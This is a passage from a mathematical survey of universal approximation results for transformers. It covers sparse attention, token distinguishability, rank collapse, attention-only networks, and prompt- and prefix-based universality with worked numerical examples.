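The number 27 identifies the whole sequence. The third token's number must lie between 1 and 1.75 and differ from 27 by a whole number, so it was 1. The second token's shifted number was therefore $1+26/4=7.5$. The same reasoning recovers the second token's original number, 0.5, and the first token's, 2.25.

Only the last token in the chain now has a number that depends on every token. In each of the remaining $s$ layers, every token adds to its own number a very large multiple of the largest number among the tokens it can attend to, until the last token's number determines the range of all the others.

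With $p$ alternating patterns, the contextual mapping takes $p(n-1)\delta^{-d}+s$ attention layers. For three two-dimensional tokens and $\delta=0.1$, the window pattern takes 202 layers and full attention takes 301. The window pattern takes fewer because the first token in the chain needs no shift. The output stage takes about three million layers in both cases.

The chain also needs very precise numbers. With four grid values per token, a sequence of 4,096 tokens contains 8,192 bits, and the last token has to store all of them in a single number.

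### The price of fewer connections

Universality does not imply that sparse attention works as well as full attention at a given depth. Zaheer and colleagues compared attention patterns in BERT-Base with 512 tokens. On the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, full attention scored 88.5, random connections with a window 85.1, random connections alone 83.0, and a window alone 76.4.

The best pattern also depends on the task. Yun and colleagues trained small networks to copy a string of 127 symbols. Their strided pattern connects each token to its $w$ nearest neighbours and to every $w$-th token. When every layer had both sets of connections, two layers were enough for 100 percent accuracy. The hub-and-ring pattern reached 30 percent with two layers and 84 percent with four. In next-word prediction, however, these two patterns performed best of those tested. Both satisfy the theorem's conditions.

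A lower bound suggests that some tasks need many more sparse layers than full ones. One such task is to find, for each of $n$ unit vectors, the vector furthest from it. Since $\|u_k-u_j\|^2=2-2u_k^{\top}u_j$, this is the vector with the smallest inner product, and a single full attention layer with hardmax can select it. Zaheer and colleagues show that, if the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture holds, a sparse network with about $n$ connections per layer needs about $n$ layers. Their argument concerns networks with one head and no hidden units in the feed-forward layers. Such a network with far fewer layers would compute far fewer than $n^2$ inner products in total, and would give a fast algorithm for deciding whether two of $n$ Boolean vectors are orthogonal, which the conjecture rules out.

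The main argument for the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture is that it follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now in doubt. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked refutation of the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would refute the strong version too. Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, if the result holds, every lower bound conditioned on either hypothesis has a false premise. The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture could still be true, but the lower bound for sparse attention would then depend on a conjecture that had lost its main support.

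The lower bound, even if it holds, is compatible with universality because the universality theorems allow feed-forward stacks of any size, which can do the part of the search that the attention layers don't.

### A test for mixing layers

Cheng and colleagues consider networks that alternate mixing layers with feed-forward layers, both with skip connections. Each mixing layer applies a map from a family $\mathcal G$ to the whole sequence, and each feed-forward layer applies a map from a family $\mathcal H$ to each token. Tokens have dimension $d\ge2$. The family $\mathcal G$ contains the zero map, so a mixing layer can leave the sequence unchanged.

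They assume two things about the feed-forward family:

1. If $h$ belongs to $\mathcal H$, so does $x\mapsto W\,h(Ax-b)$ for all $d\times d$ matrices $W$ and $A$ and every vector $b$.
2. At least one function in $\mathcal H$ is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input, and is not affine.

These assumptions are weak. A layer with a single ReLU unit satisfies them, because transforming its input or output linearly gives another such layer. A layer without a nonlinearity does not satisfy them, and neither does one with the activation $t^2$, which is not Lipschitz. The layers can be this narrow because the theorem allows unlimited depth. The theorem relies on *Interpolation, Approximation and Controllability of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), by the same four mathematicians, which treats such stacks as systems that move points through space in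 continuous time. A deep enough stack can bring any finite set of distinct points as close as desired to any prescribed targets. In one dimension, points moving in this way could not pass one another, so $d$ must be at least 2.

The mixing layers then only have to produce distinct points. Let $G$ be a group of reorderings of the positions. The family $\mathcal G$ satisfies token distinguishability under $G$ if, for every finite set of sequences without repeated tokens, there is a stack of mixing layers, with no feed-forward layers, that makes all the output tokens of any two sequences in the set different whenever the two are not reorderings of each other under $G$. This condition requires a contextual mapping but does not prescribe how to compute it.

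Under the two assumptions on $\mathcal H$ and token distinguishability, the main theorem establishes universality, meaning that the network can approximate every continuous $G$-equivariant function in average error on any compact set. The proof has the same stages as the 2019 proof, and for grid sequences with repeated tokens it only bounds the size of the outputs.

### Why two sequences are enough

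Token distinguishability is a condition on every finite set of sequences, so it would be hard to check directly. Cheng and colleagues show that checking sets of two sequences is enough if the output of the mixing layer is an analytic function of its weights. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. Unless it is zero everywhere, it can be zero only on a set of measure zero.

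For two fixed sequences, the squared distance between an output token of one and an output token of the other is a function of the weights. If at least one choice of weights makes this distance positive, almost every choice does. A finite set of sequences has finitely many such distances. Each rules out a set of weights of measure zero, and the union of finitely many such sets also has measure zero. The 161,700 sets of three tokens in the previous section give about 118 billion pairs of tokens from different sets, yet almost every choice of weights separates all of these pairs at once. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore separate them all with probability 1.

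The sequences $(1,2,5,6)$ and $(1,3,4,6)$ illustrate the argument. No single hardmax layer can distinguish them at the token 1. Suppose a softmax head gives token $x_k$ the score $c\,x_k$. With $c=0$, the weighted average of the tokens is 3.5 in both sequences. With $c=1$ the averages are 5.659 and 5.619, and with $c=2$ they are 5.880 and 5.957. The order reverses, so the averages must be equal somewhere between $c=1$ and $c=2$. They are equal only at $c=0$ and $c\approx\pm1.128$. The hardmax average, by contrast, jumps when $c$ changes sign, so it is not an analytic function of $c$.

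For any two sequences $X$ and $Y$, suppose that a token of $X$ and a token of $Y$ receive the same output for all weights. Setting the value matrix to zero shows that the two tokens are equal. Scaling up the keys then makes one token dominate each average, so the dominant tokens must also be equal. Removing them and comparing the next largest terms, one pair at a time, shows that $X$ and $Y$ are reorderings of each other.

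The only property of the exponential function that this argument uses is its growth. Cheng and colleagues replace $\exp(q^{\top}k)$ with any positive analytic kernel $\kappa(q,k)$ that satisfies a growth condition. For almost every key matrix, scaling up the keys must send the ratio of the kernel values for two different tokens to zero or infinity. One mixing layer is then enough if every token attends to every other.

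### The layers that pass

The framework covers the following layers. The last column describes the continuous functions that each network can approximate without an added positional encoding.

| Mixing layer | How it combines tokens | Functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | weights proportional to $\exp(q^{\top}k)$ | permutation equivariant |
| Gaussian kernel attention | weights proportional to $\exp(-\gamma\lVert q-k\rVert^2)$ | permutation equivariant |
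| Performer | random features that approximate softmax | permutation equivariant, for almost every draw |
| Skyformer | Gaussian weights that need not sum to 1 | permutation equivariant |
| Sparse attention | any of the first three kernels on a connected pattern | those with the pattern's symmetries |
| Linformer | softmax over a few learned combinations of the tokens | all |
| Circular convolution | fixed weights on nearby tokens in a ring | equivariant under rotation |

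Universality in average error does not require different tokens to attend to different things. For example, the kernel $\exp(w^{\top}(q+k))$, which is also on the list, splits into a factor for the query and a factor for the key. The query's factor cancels when the weights are normalised, so every token receives the same weighted average, although the weights still depend on the input.

For sparse attention, the framework shows that $m$ attention layers are enough if information can travel between any two positions within $m$ layers. It needs no chain, hub or regular cycle of patterns. For three tokens with a window, two layers are enough, compared with 202 in the explicit construction. A positional encoding is often unnecessary too. In a row of six tokens with a window, reversal is the only reordering that preserves all the connections, so the network can approximate every continuous function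 that is equivariant under reversal. Large random patterns almost always have no symmetry, so they impose no such restriction.

The shortcut through analyticity does not apply to one common form of linear attention, because its feature map joins a straight line to an exponential curve. Token distinguishability may still hold for that layer, but one would have to prove it for all finite sets. Cheng and colleagues leave open how many such layers universality requires, and they do not cover layer normalisation.

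### Sizes and weights against a general test

The sparse construction of Yun and colleagues specifies every threshold in the sweep and gives the number of layers for each stage in terms of $d$, $n$ and $\delta$, so one can compute how large the network becomes and how much precision it needs. But an explicit construction requires a new proof for each new type of layer. Alberti and colleagues, for example, proved universality for Linformer and Performer separately by building attention heads that approximate a sum over tokens, and the Performer needed an additional feed-forward layer after the attention.

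The framework handles both with the same lemma about pairs of sequences, and it gave the first universality proof for Gaussian kernel attention. It bounds the number of mixing layers, but not the number of feed-forward layers, the size of the weights, or how close two ids can be. Kajitsuka and Sato's lower bound on that distance, $10^{-183{,}533}$ for ten unit vectors, is useless in practice, but it shows that precision is a problem. This is easy to miss in a result that holds for "almost every choice of weights", because two ids can differ and still be too close for any computer to tell apart.

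### A layer that fails

Adding up all the tokens with equal weights fails the test. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) gives the general form of a linear layer that is permutation equivariant:

$$L(X)_i=L_1x_i+L_2\sum_{j\ne i}x_j,$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are $d\times d$ matrices. A stack of such layers has the same form, so each output token depends only on the corresponding input token and the sum of the sequence. The sequences $(1,2,5,6)$ and $(1,3,4,6)$ both have the sum 14. The token 1 therefore receives the same output in both, whatever the weights and however many layers the stack has. Placing these numbers on a line in a higher-dimensional space does not help.

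Yet *On Universal Equivariant Set Networks* (2019) proves that networks with this layer are universal. It starts from PointNet, which processes each point of a set separately and so cannot approximate all equivariant functions, and adds a single linear layer that passes the sum to every point. The token-wise network can transform the points before the sum, for example with the map from $a$ to $2^a$ that separated these two sequences in the previous section. Token distinguishability excludes this step because it applies only to the mixing layers. It is therefore sufficient but not necessary, although Cheng and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement.

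Either of two small changes lets the sum distinguish different sequences. One is to apply a nonlinear function to each token inside the mixing layer before adding, as Cheng and colleagues propose. The other is to give the positions different weights, as Linformer does when it combines the tokens into a single one. Its softmax then has only one score and always returns 1, so each token receives the same linear combination $W_V\sum_j f_jx_j$ with learned weights $f_j$. For any two different sequences, almost every choice of the $f_j$ gives different combinations. One weighted sum with $n$ coefficients, sent to every token, is therefore enough mixing for universality in average error, provided that the feed-forward layers perform the remaining computation.

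## Attention without feed-forward layers: the obstacle and the learned prefix

In the constructions so far, attention identifies the sequence and feed-forward layers compute the outputs. Without feed-forward layers, the softmax is the only nonlinear part of the network. On some inputs the softmax has no effect, which limits what attention can do alone.

### Why identical tokens are an obstacle

If every input token is the same vector $x$, a network of attention layers, skip connections and token-wise affine maps $x\mapsto Ax+b$ computes $Mx+c$ for some fixed $M$ and $c$, however many heads and layers it has. The attention weights have no effect on the output in this case, as in the counterexample for relative encodings, so each attention layer acts as a linear map on $x$ and the tokens remain identical. The whole network is therefore a composition of affine maps, which is affine. The same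 holds for an input of one token, and with causal masks or relative encodings.

Now let $d=1$ and take the target that squares every token, for tokens between 0 and 1. On the sequence $(x,\dots,x)$ the error is $e(x)=x^2-Mx-c$. The affine part cancels in the combination

$$e(0)-2e(\tfrac12)+e(1)=0-\tfrac12+1=\tfrac12.$$

If the error were smaller than ⅛ at all three points, the left side would be smaller than ½. The worst-case error is therefore at least ⅛, and on these inputs the function $x-\tfrac18$ attains that bound.

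For a single token, the average error cannot vanish either, because the best affine function, $x-\tfrac16$, has a root-mean-square error of 0.075. For $n\ge2$, the argument does not show whether the average error can vanish, because sequences of identical tokens have measure zero and attention can be strongly nonlinear on other sequences. For example, a head that gives token $k$ the score $cx_k$ returns almost exactly $\max(x_1,x_2)$ when $c$ is large, although it returns $x$ when both tokens equal $x$.

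Two common components avoid the obstacle. Layer normalisation divides each token by its own standard deviation, which is a nonlinear operation. Absolute positional encodings make identical tokens different. If the encoding adds 0 to the first token and 1 to the second, the input $(x,x)$ becomes $(x,x+1)$, and a head can give the first token the average

$$x+\sigma(wx),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

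### Rank collapse

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) shows that removing the skip connections as well causes a different problem, in which the tokens tend to become identical as the depth grows. The paper calls this rank collapse because a matrix with identical columns has rank one.

In a small example, the tokens are ½ and −½, and a single head has all its weights equal to 1. The first token has scores ¼ and −¼, so its attention weights are 0.622 and 0.378, and its output is 0.122. By symmetry, the other output is −0.122. A second layer gives ±0.0018, and a third gives about ±0.000000006.

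To see why the collapse is so fast, write each token as $x_k=\bar x+r_k$, where $\bar x$ is a common vector and the $r_k$ are small. The score of token $k$ for token $j$ is $x_k^{\top}Wx_j$ for some matrix $W$. The softmax ignores terms that do not depend on $k$, which leaves

$$r_k^{\top}W\bar x+r_k^{\top}Wr_j.$$

Only the second term can make one token's attention weights differ from another's, and it is second order in the $r_k$. Each output is $\bar x$ plus an average of the $r_k$ with that token's weights, so the outputs differ only to third order.

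Let $R_L$ be the distance between the sequence after $L$ layers and the nearest sequence of identical tokens. For $H$ heads per layer, keys of length $m$ and weights bounded by a constant $\beta$, the theorem gives

$$\sqrt C\,R_L\le\big(\sqrt C\,R_0\big)^{3^L},\qquad C=\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt m}.$$

If $\sqrt C\,R_0=0.9$, the bound falls to 0.73 after one layer, 0.058 after three and $8\times10^{-12}$ after five. The convergence is doubly exponential because the exponent $3^L$ grows exponentially.

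The theorem guarantees collapse only when $\sqrt C\,R_0<1$, although Dong and colleagues observed it far outside that range. Large weights can prevent collapse by making every token's query match its own key much better than any other. The head then returns nearly the same sequence it received, so a network of any fixed depth can preserve its input. Universality theorems allow weights of any size, so rank collapse, unlike the affine obstacle, does not rule out universality.

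With skip connections, the input also reaches the output along a path that bypasses every attention layer. In the example, adding the skip term changes the output from 0.122 to 0.622, and the tokens move apart. Dong and colleagues prove that, at any depth, infinitely many choices of weights keep the tokens at least as far from identical as they started. Their simplest choice sets all value matrices to zero, so the network returns its input unchanged, and they leave finding a more informative lower bound as an open problem.

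Feed-forward layers only slow the collapse in this analysis, by multiplying $C$ by the largest factor by which they can stretch distances. The argument is that layer normalisation does not help because rescaling cannot increase the rank of a matrix. The affine obstacle has different remedies, since a network with skip connections is still affine when all tokens are identical, whereas a feed-forward layer can square those tokens.

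### Adding one constant token

One extra token that is the same in every input removes the affine obstacle. Give it a coordinate equal to 1 where all $n$ input tokens have 0, like the start token that allowed a masked head to count positions. Let the keys and values of a head read only this coordinate, so that every input token has score 0 and value 0. If the constant token has the score $s$, its attention weight is

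$$\frac{e^s}{e^s+n}=\sigma(s-\log n).$$

The query can make $s$ any affine function $w^{\top}x+\theta$ of the token $x$ that is attending. With $N$ such heads, the layer adds to $x$ the vector

$$\sum_{i=1}^N\alpha_i\,\sigma\big(w_i^{\top}x+\theta_i-\log n\big),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the transformed value of the constant token in head $i$. This is a network with one hidden layer and sigmoid activation, applied to each token separately. By Cybenko's theorem, it can approximate every continuous token-wise function on a compact set in worst-case error. Two heads are already enough to square a number between 0 and 1 with an error below 0.01, since there

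$$x^2\approx45\,\big[\sigma(\tfrac x2-1)+\sigma(-\tfrac x2-1)\big]-24.2.$$

For a fixed length, the $\theta_i$ can absorb the $\log n$ term. If the length changes but the model's parameters do not, every threshold shifts. For example, a constant token that receives attention weight ½ among 4 input tokens receives only 0.01 among 400.

Universality theorems that use feed-forward layers therefore hold without them, given a constant token. In the one-layer construction of Kajitsuka and Sato, each of the two feed-forward networks needs only one hidden layer. Replacing both with attention gives three attention layers, and the middle one ignores the constant token by giving it a very low score. For a fixed sequence length, this network can approximate every continuous, permutation equivariant function in average error. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) and *Attention Mechanism,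 Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) instead avoid feed-forward layers by applying a linear map to the whole sequence before the attention.

### Feed-forward neurons as attention heads

*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) uses a constant token to reproduce a feed-forward layer exactly. The layer's activation is SiLU, $t\,\sigma(t)$, which many language models use. Each hidden unit becomes one head of size 1, with a mask that lets each token attend only to itself and to the constant token.

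Suppose the hidden unit computes $t=v^{\top}x$. The head gives the token's own key the score 0 and the constant token the score $-t$. The softmax over these two scores is

$$\big(\sigma(t),\ \sigma(-t)\big).$$

The token's own value is $t$ and the constant token's value is 0, so the average is $t\,\sigma(t)$, as required. Because the mask hides all other tokens, no $\log n$ appears, and the same weights work at every sequence length.

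The construction also approximates other activations. $\mathrm{SiLU}(kt)/k$ differs from $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ by at most $0.2785/k$, so $k=28$ makes the error smaller than 0.01. A rescaled SiLU matches GeLU to within about 0.02.

Applying this construction to every layer converts a whole transformer into one that has only attention, but with many more heads. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each feed-forward layer becomes 2,048 heads. The construction needs skip connections because the heads output zero at the constant token, so without them the token would vanish after one layer. The proof also assumes that layer normalisation leaves the extra coordinate unchanged, which is not true of ordinary layer normalisation.

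Huben and Morris show that the weights can approximate the unusual mask as closely as desired. They give each token extra coordinates that record its position, and the head uses these to add a large number to every permitted score. However, they expect such a network to train poorly.

The conversion shows that a softmax head has enough nonlinearity to replace a hidden unit. But the mask stops these heads from mixing input tokens, so they are in effect a feed-forward layer in a different form, and the conversion does not show that mixing tokens can replace token-wise computation.

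### One fixed head with a learned prefix

The constructions above store the target function in the heads' weights, but a prefix can store it instead. Prefix-tuning, a method for adapting large models, places trainable vectors before the input of every attention layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A prefix also removes the affine obstacle for a single input token, because the token divides its attention between itself and the prefix in proportions that depend on the input.

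Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that one attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given a suitable prefix. The input is a single vector $x$ on the $m$-dimensional unit sphere, where $m\ge8$, so it has $m+1$ coordinates. For every continuous function $f$ from this sphere to vectors with $m+1$ coordinates and every $\varepsilon>0$, some prefix makes the worst-case error at most $\varepsilon$. The head's weights do not depend on $f$ or $\varepsilon$.

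The head works with tokens made of three blocks, each of length $m+1$. The input token is $(x,0,0)$, and prefix token $k$ is $(0,\lambda p_k,f(p_k))$, where $p_k$ is a chosen point on the sphere and $\lambda$ is a large number. The scores compare the input's first block with the prefix token's second block, and the values read the third. The input gives itself a very low score, so the output is close to

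$$g(x)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^N e^{\lambda\langle x,p_k\rangle}f(p_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^N e^{\lambda\langle x,p_k\rangle}}.$$

For unit vectors, $\|x-p_k\|^2=2-2\langle x,p_k\rangle$, so the points $p_k$ nearest $x$ have the highest scores. The head therefore averages known values of $f$, giving most weight to the values at points near $x$. Without the restriction to the sphere, a long vector $p_k$ could score higher than a shorter one nearer to $x$.

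The proof first blurs $f$ by averaging it over the sphere with weights proportional to $e^{\lambda\langle x,y\rangle}$. A large $\lambda$ makes the blurred function close to $f$. The proof then replaces this average with a sum over $N$ points and shows that the softmax denominator is nearly constant when the points are spread evenly.

### How long the prefix must be

If $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs, Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix length of order

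$$N=O\big(\varepsilon^{-10-14m-4m^2}\big)$$

is enough. For $m=8$ the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about $10^{114}$. They compare this with the usual growth of $\varepsilon^{-m}$ in the number of trained parameters of a neural network, and ask whether prefix-tuning is inherently less efficient or their bound is too loose.

The bound is far too loose. Choose the points $p_k$ so that every $x$ on the sphere lies within a distance $\delta$ of one of them, which takes on the order of $\delta^{-m}$ points. A point more than $2\delta$ from $x$ has a squared distance at least $3\delta^2$ larger than the nearest point, so its weight is smaller by a factor of at least

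$$e^{3\lambda\delta^2/2}.$$

For large $\lambda$, these distant points together have negligible weight. The head then averages values of $f$ at points within $2\delta$ of $x$, so the error is at most about $2L\delta$. A prefix length of order $(L/\varepsilon)^m$ is therefore enough, and for $m=8$ halving the error multiplies the length by 256. This argument works for every $m\ge1$ and does not require the denominator to be nearly constant. On a circle, for example, 63 evenly spaced points come within 0.05 of every input, so with $L=1$ the error of a steep enough head is at most slightly more than 0.05.

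The prefix vectors must grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because $\lambda$ multiplies the second block of every prefix token and must grow roughly like $\varepsilon^{-2}$, up to a logarithm. Petrov and colleagues suggest that this may explain why trained prefixes have larger norms than ordinary token embeddings.

### Random weights instead of designed ones

The attention head in Petrov and colleagues' construction has very specific weights, which training on real data is unlikely to produce. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) show that random weights also work. They use a single softmax attention layer with one head and Gaussian weights, and choose only the vectors placed before the input, known as a soft prompt.

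Their prompt makes attention imitate a Gaussian average, in which a sample point $x_i$ has a weight proportional to $e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}$ for some width $h$. Expanding the square gives the exponent

$$-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2h^2}+\frac{\langle x,x_i\rangle}{h^2}-\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2}.$$

The first term is the same for every sample point and cancels in the softmax. The rest is an affine function of $x$, so a head can compute it if the input token has an extra coordinate equal to 1. Inputs no longer have to lie on a sphere, because the last term corrects for the length of $x_i$.

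For an input of dimension $d$, each prompt vector must satisfy $d+1$ linear equations for its score and one for its value. Random square weight matrices of size at least $d+2$ almost surely allow a solution. Adding a further constant to all the prompt's scores makes the input's attention to itself exponentially small. In an ordinary transformer, the head size would also have to be at least $d+1$, since smaller query and key matrices cannot produce every affine function of $x$.

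Hsu and Lai obtain a squared error of order $N^{-2/(2+m)}$, up to logarithmic factors, from $N$ noisy samples of a function with a Lipschitz bound on an $m$-dimensional surface. No method can improve on this rate in general. For $m=8$, halving the error, which quarters the squared error, takes about a thousand times as many prompt tokens. The exponent is slightly worse than in the argument above because the prompt has to average out the noise.

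Prompts can also control deeper fixed networks. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses eight layers with feed-forward parts and shortens the prompt by giving the first feed-forward layer a special activation. Networks with this activation reach any precision at a fixed size, so the prompt does not have to describe a larger network to make the approximation more accurate.

### From single tokens to sequences

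With several input tokens, a prefix affects a head in a limited way. Let $\pi_j$ be the share of token $j$'s attention that goes to the prefix. The head's output at token $j$ is then

$$(1-\pi_j)\,u_j+\pi_j\,g(x_j),$$

where $u_j$ is the output without a prefix and $g(x_j)$ is the weighted average of the prefix values. The prefix can draw attention away from the input tokens, but it cannot change the proportions in which token $j$ attends to them. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, explains why this is compatible with universality. The prefix describes the target function, so the tokens only have to attend to that description in the right way.

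If the input tokens attend only to the prefix, the same head applies $g$ to each of them. Petrov and colleagues try to ensure this by setting the attention score from input token $i$ to input token $j$ to $M\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$, with $M$ very negative. But two unit vectors can have a negative inner product, which makes the score very large, so these tokens attend to input tokens instead of the prefix. Adding a coordinate equal to 1 to every input token repairs the proof, because the head can use it to lower all scores between input tokens by the same amount.

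General sequence-to-sequence functions need mixing between tokens, and here the construction uses more than attention. It relies on a variant of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which writes a continuous function of $D$ variables between 0 and 1 as

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_D)=g\Big(3\sum_{p=1}^D3^{-p}\psi(x_p)\Big).$$

The inner function $\psi$ is the same for every $f$, while the continuous one-variable function $g$ depends on $f$. The sum combines all $D$ numbers into one by interleaving their digits, much as a context id encodes a sequence.

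For $n$ tokens, Petrov and colleagues use one attention layer to compute $\psi$, another to form the sum, and one more for each output token, for a total of $n+2$. Feed-forward layers and positional encodings supply the factors $3^{-p}$. Greater precision requires a longer prefix but no extra layers. An earlier construction by Wang and colleagues (2023), based on the theorem of Yun and colleagues, needs more layers as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the thesis, Petrov reduces the $n+2$ layers to three by having the last layer compute all the outputs at once from the packed number and each token's position.

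The construction yields a weaker result than Petrov and colleagues state. They describe $\psi$ as Lipschitz, but its values lie in the Cantor set, which contains no interval, so a continuous $\psi$ would have to be constant. An attention head is continuous, so it must be inaccurate near the jumps of $\psi$, where the packed number can take values that belong to quite different sequences. The set of these inputs can be made arbitrarily small, so the argument supports universality in average error but not in worst-case error.

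Petrov and colleagues do not expect trained models to contain this construction. They suggest that in practice a prefix changes how a model processes individual tokens, while the attention patterns learned in training still mix information across tokens. Prefix-tuning would then work well on new tasks that need no new attention patterns.

### Prefixes from a finite vocabulary

A learned prefix can contain any vectors, but a typed prompt can contain only tokens from a finite vocabulary. In *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Ma, Xu and Cai prove that under this restriction a single-layer transformer without positional encoding is not a universal approximator, however long the prompt is.

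Suppose the input is one number $x$ and the vocabulary has $K$ tokens. Without positional encoding, only the number of times $c_k$ that each token occurs in the prompt matters. The output of a softmax head has the form

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^K c_k\,y_k\,e^{a_kx+b_k}}{D(x)},$$

where $y_k$ is the value of token $k$, $a_kx+b_k$ is its score and the denominator $D(x)$ is positive. A sum of $K$ exponentials has at most $K-1$ zeros unless it is zero everywhere. With ten tokens in the vocabulary, the output therefore changes sign at most nine times. If the target alternates between 1 and −1 at eleven points, the network must be wrong by at least 1 at one of them.

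Absolute positional encodings can restore universality, because the same word becomes a different vector at each position. The positive theorem concerns attention with an ordinary activation $\sigma$ such as ReLU in place of the softmax. Apart from fixed matrices, the output is then

$$\sum_i y_i\,\sigma\big((v_i+P_i)^{\top}x\big),$$

where $v_i$ is the key part of the word at position $i$, $y_i$ is its value and $P_i$ is the positional vector. This is a network with one hidden layer whose weights come from the prompt. If the sums $v+P_i$ come arbitrarily close to every vector, any weight vector the network needs is available, to any precision, at some position. At positions where no word is suitable, the prompt uses one with value 0.

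The output weights also have to come from the vocabulary. The values 1, −1, √2 and 0 are enough, because sums of the form $q\sqrt2\pm l$ with whole numbers $q$ and $l$ come arbitrarily close to every real number. For a weight of 0.2, for example, the prompt can use √2 five times and −1 seven times at suitable positions. This gives $5\sqrt2-7\approx0.07$ as a rough first approximation, and larger $q$ and $l$ can come closer.

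 Using them fifteen and twenty-one times gives 0.213.

For ReLU, the sums $v+P_i$ only need to fill a cube around zero densely, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda t)=\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for positive $\lambda$ and the output weights can make up the difference in scale. For an exponential activation, any small ball is enough. Differences between nearby exponentials approximate derivatives, as in

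$$\frac{e^{(w+\eta)x}-e^{wx}}{\eta}\approx x\,e^{wx},$$

and repeating this step produces every polynomial multiplied by $e^{wx}$.

The negative theorem covers softmax, but Ma, Xu and Cai leave open whether the positive theorems can be extended to it. One difficulty is that words with value 0 still count in the softmax denominator, so the filler at unsuitable positions reduces the attention weight on the rest of the prompt. The positive theorems also need prompts of unlimited length. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum context length has only finitely many prompts, so prompting can make it compute only finitely many functions.

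### Storing the target in the input embedding

The target can also be encoded in the embedding, the matrix that converts each input token into the vector the network processes. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) constructs attention-only networks with fixed weights that can reproduce any attention-only transformer of a given size. For every such transformer $T$, there is an embedding matrix that makes the fixed network's output exactly equal to $T(X)$ for every input $X$ of any length. Random weights have this property with probability 1.

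The embedding needs enough dimensions for every sequence of heads through which information can pass. Its dimension grows in proportion to the number of layers $L$ with one head per layer, but like $H^L$ with $H\ge2$ heads per layer. To reproduce six layers with tokens of length 512 and keys of length 64, the construction uses 3,584 dimensions with one head per layer and about 173 million with eight. Liu and colleagues prove that any construction that copies the target's attention weights needs at least $H^{L/2}$ dimensions.

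They point out that this is not universal approximation, since the fixed network reproduces other transformers, not arbitrary functions. For example, the affine obstacle still prevents the fixed network from squaring a number when all tokens are identical. The embedding acts linearly on each token, so the network remains linear on such inputs, whatever the embedding.

Liu and colleagues also trained only the embedding and the output matrix of such networks. On a task with two successive retrieval steps, where random guessing is 20 percent accurate, the designed network reached 33 percent with attention alone, 54 percent with skip connections, and 100 percent with skip connections and layer normalisation. A fully trained network reached 52, 58 and 100 percent in the same three configurations. A fully trained attention-only network with one more layer reached 99.5 percent on a harder task with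 three retrieval steps, so missing nonlinearity does not explain the low scores of the attention-only networks. The added components therefore probably helped more by making training easier than by enlarging the class of functions the network can represent.

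## One attention head as a lookup table

In April 2025, Hude Liu, Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu, Zhao Song and Han Liu published a universality theorem for a single attention layer with one head and no feed-forward network. Their paper, *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*, places one other layer in front of the attention, which they call a sum of linear transformations. It maps the input sequence $X$ to

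$$\mathrm{Linear}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{H}P_iXQ_i+R,$$

where the matrices $P_i$, $Q_i$ and $R$ do not depend on $X$. Their Theorem 4.1 covers every continuous function $f$ from a compact set of $d\times n$ matrices to $d\times n$ matrices. For every $\varepsilon>0$, some layer of this kind and some single-head softmax attention layer satisfy

$$\sup_X\|\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Linear}(X))-f(X)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

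The target function does not have to be permutation equivariant, and the bound applies to the worst-case error. By contrast, Kajitsuka and Sato's theorem for one attention layer uses two feed-forward networks and bounds only the average error.

The head works as a lookup table, much like the head with a learned prefix in the previous section. That head compared a single input token with stored points, but this one can compare the whole sequence with stored sequences because the added layer first combines all the tokens.

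### Finding the nearest centre

Let $z$ be the vector of $dn$ numbers that lists the tokens of $X$ one after another. The proof covers the domain with a grid of $G$ points $v_1,\dots,v_G$, called grid centres, and gives each centre the score

$$s_j=v_j^{\top}z-\tfrac12\|v_j\|^2.$$

Since $\|z-v_j\|^2=\|z\|^2-2s_j$, the centre nearest to the input has the highest score. The network multiplies the scores by a large number $\lambda$, applies a softmax and averages the target's values at the centres:

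$$g(X)=\sum_{j=1}^{G}w_j\,f(v_j),\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{\lambda s_j}}{\sum_l e^{\lambda s_l}}.$$

Hsu and Lai's prompt computes the same kind of average for a single vector, with $\lambda=1/h^2$.

Suppose the input has two tokens of one number each, both between 0 and 1, and the target is $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1x_2,\,x_1)$. With the values 0, 0.5 and 1 for each token, there are nine centres. The input $(0.4,\,0.9)$ gives these scores and weights:

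| Centre | Score | Stored value | Weight, $\lambda=10$ | Weight, $\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.475 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.408 | 0.9989 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.400 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.193 | 0.0006 |
| (0, 1) | 0.400 | (0, 0) | 0.193 | 0.0006 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.325 | (0, 0) | 0.091 | 0.0000 |
| (1, 1) | 0.300 | (1, 1) | 0.071 | 0.0000 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.225 | (0.5, 1) | 0.033 | 0.0000 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.075 | (0, 0.5) | 0.007 | 0.0000 |
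| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.004 | 0.0000 |
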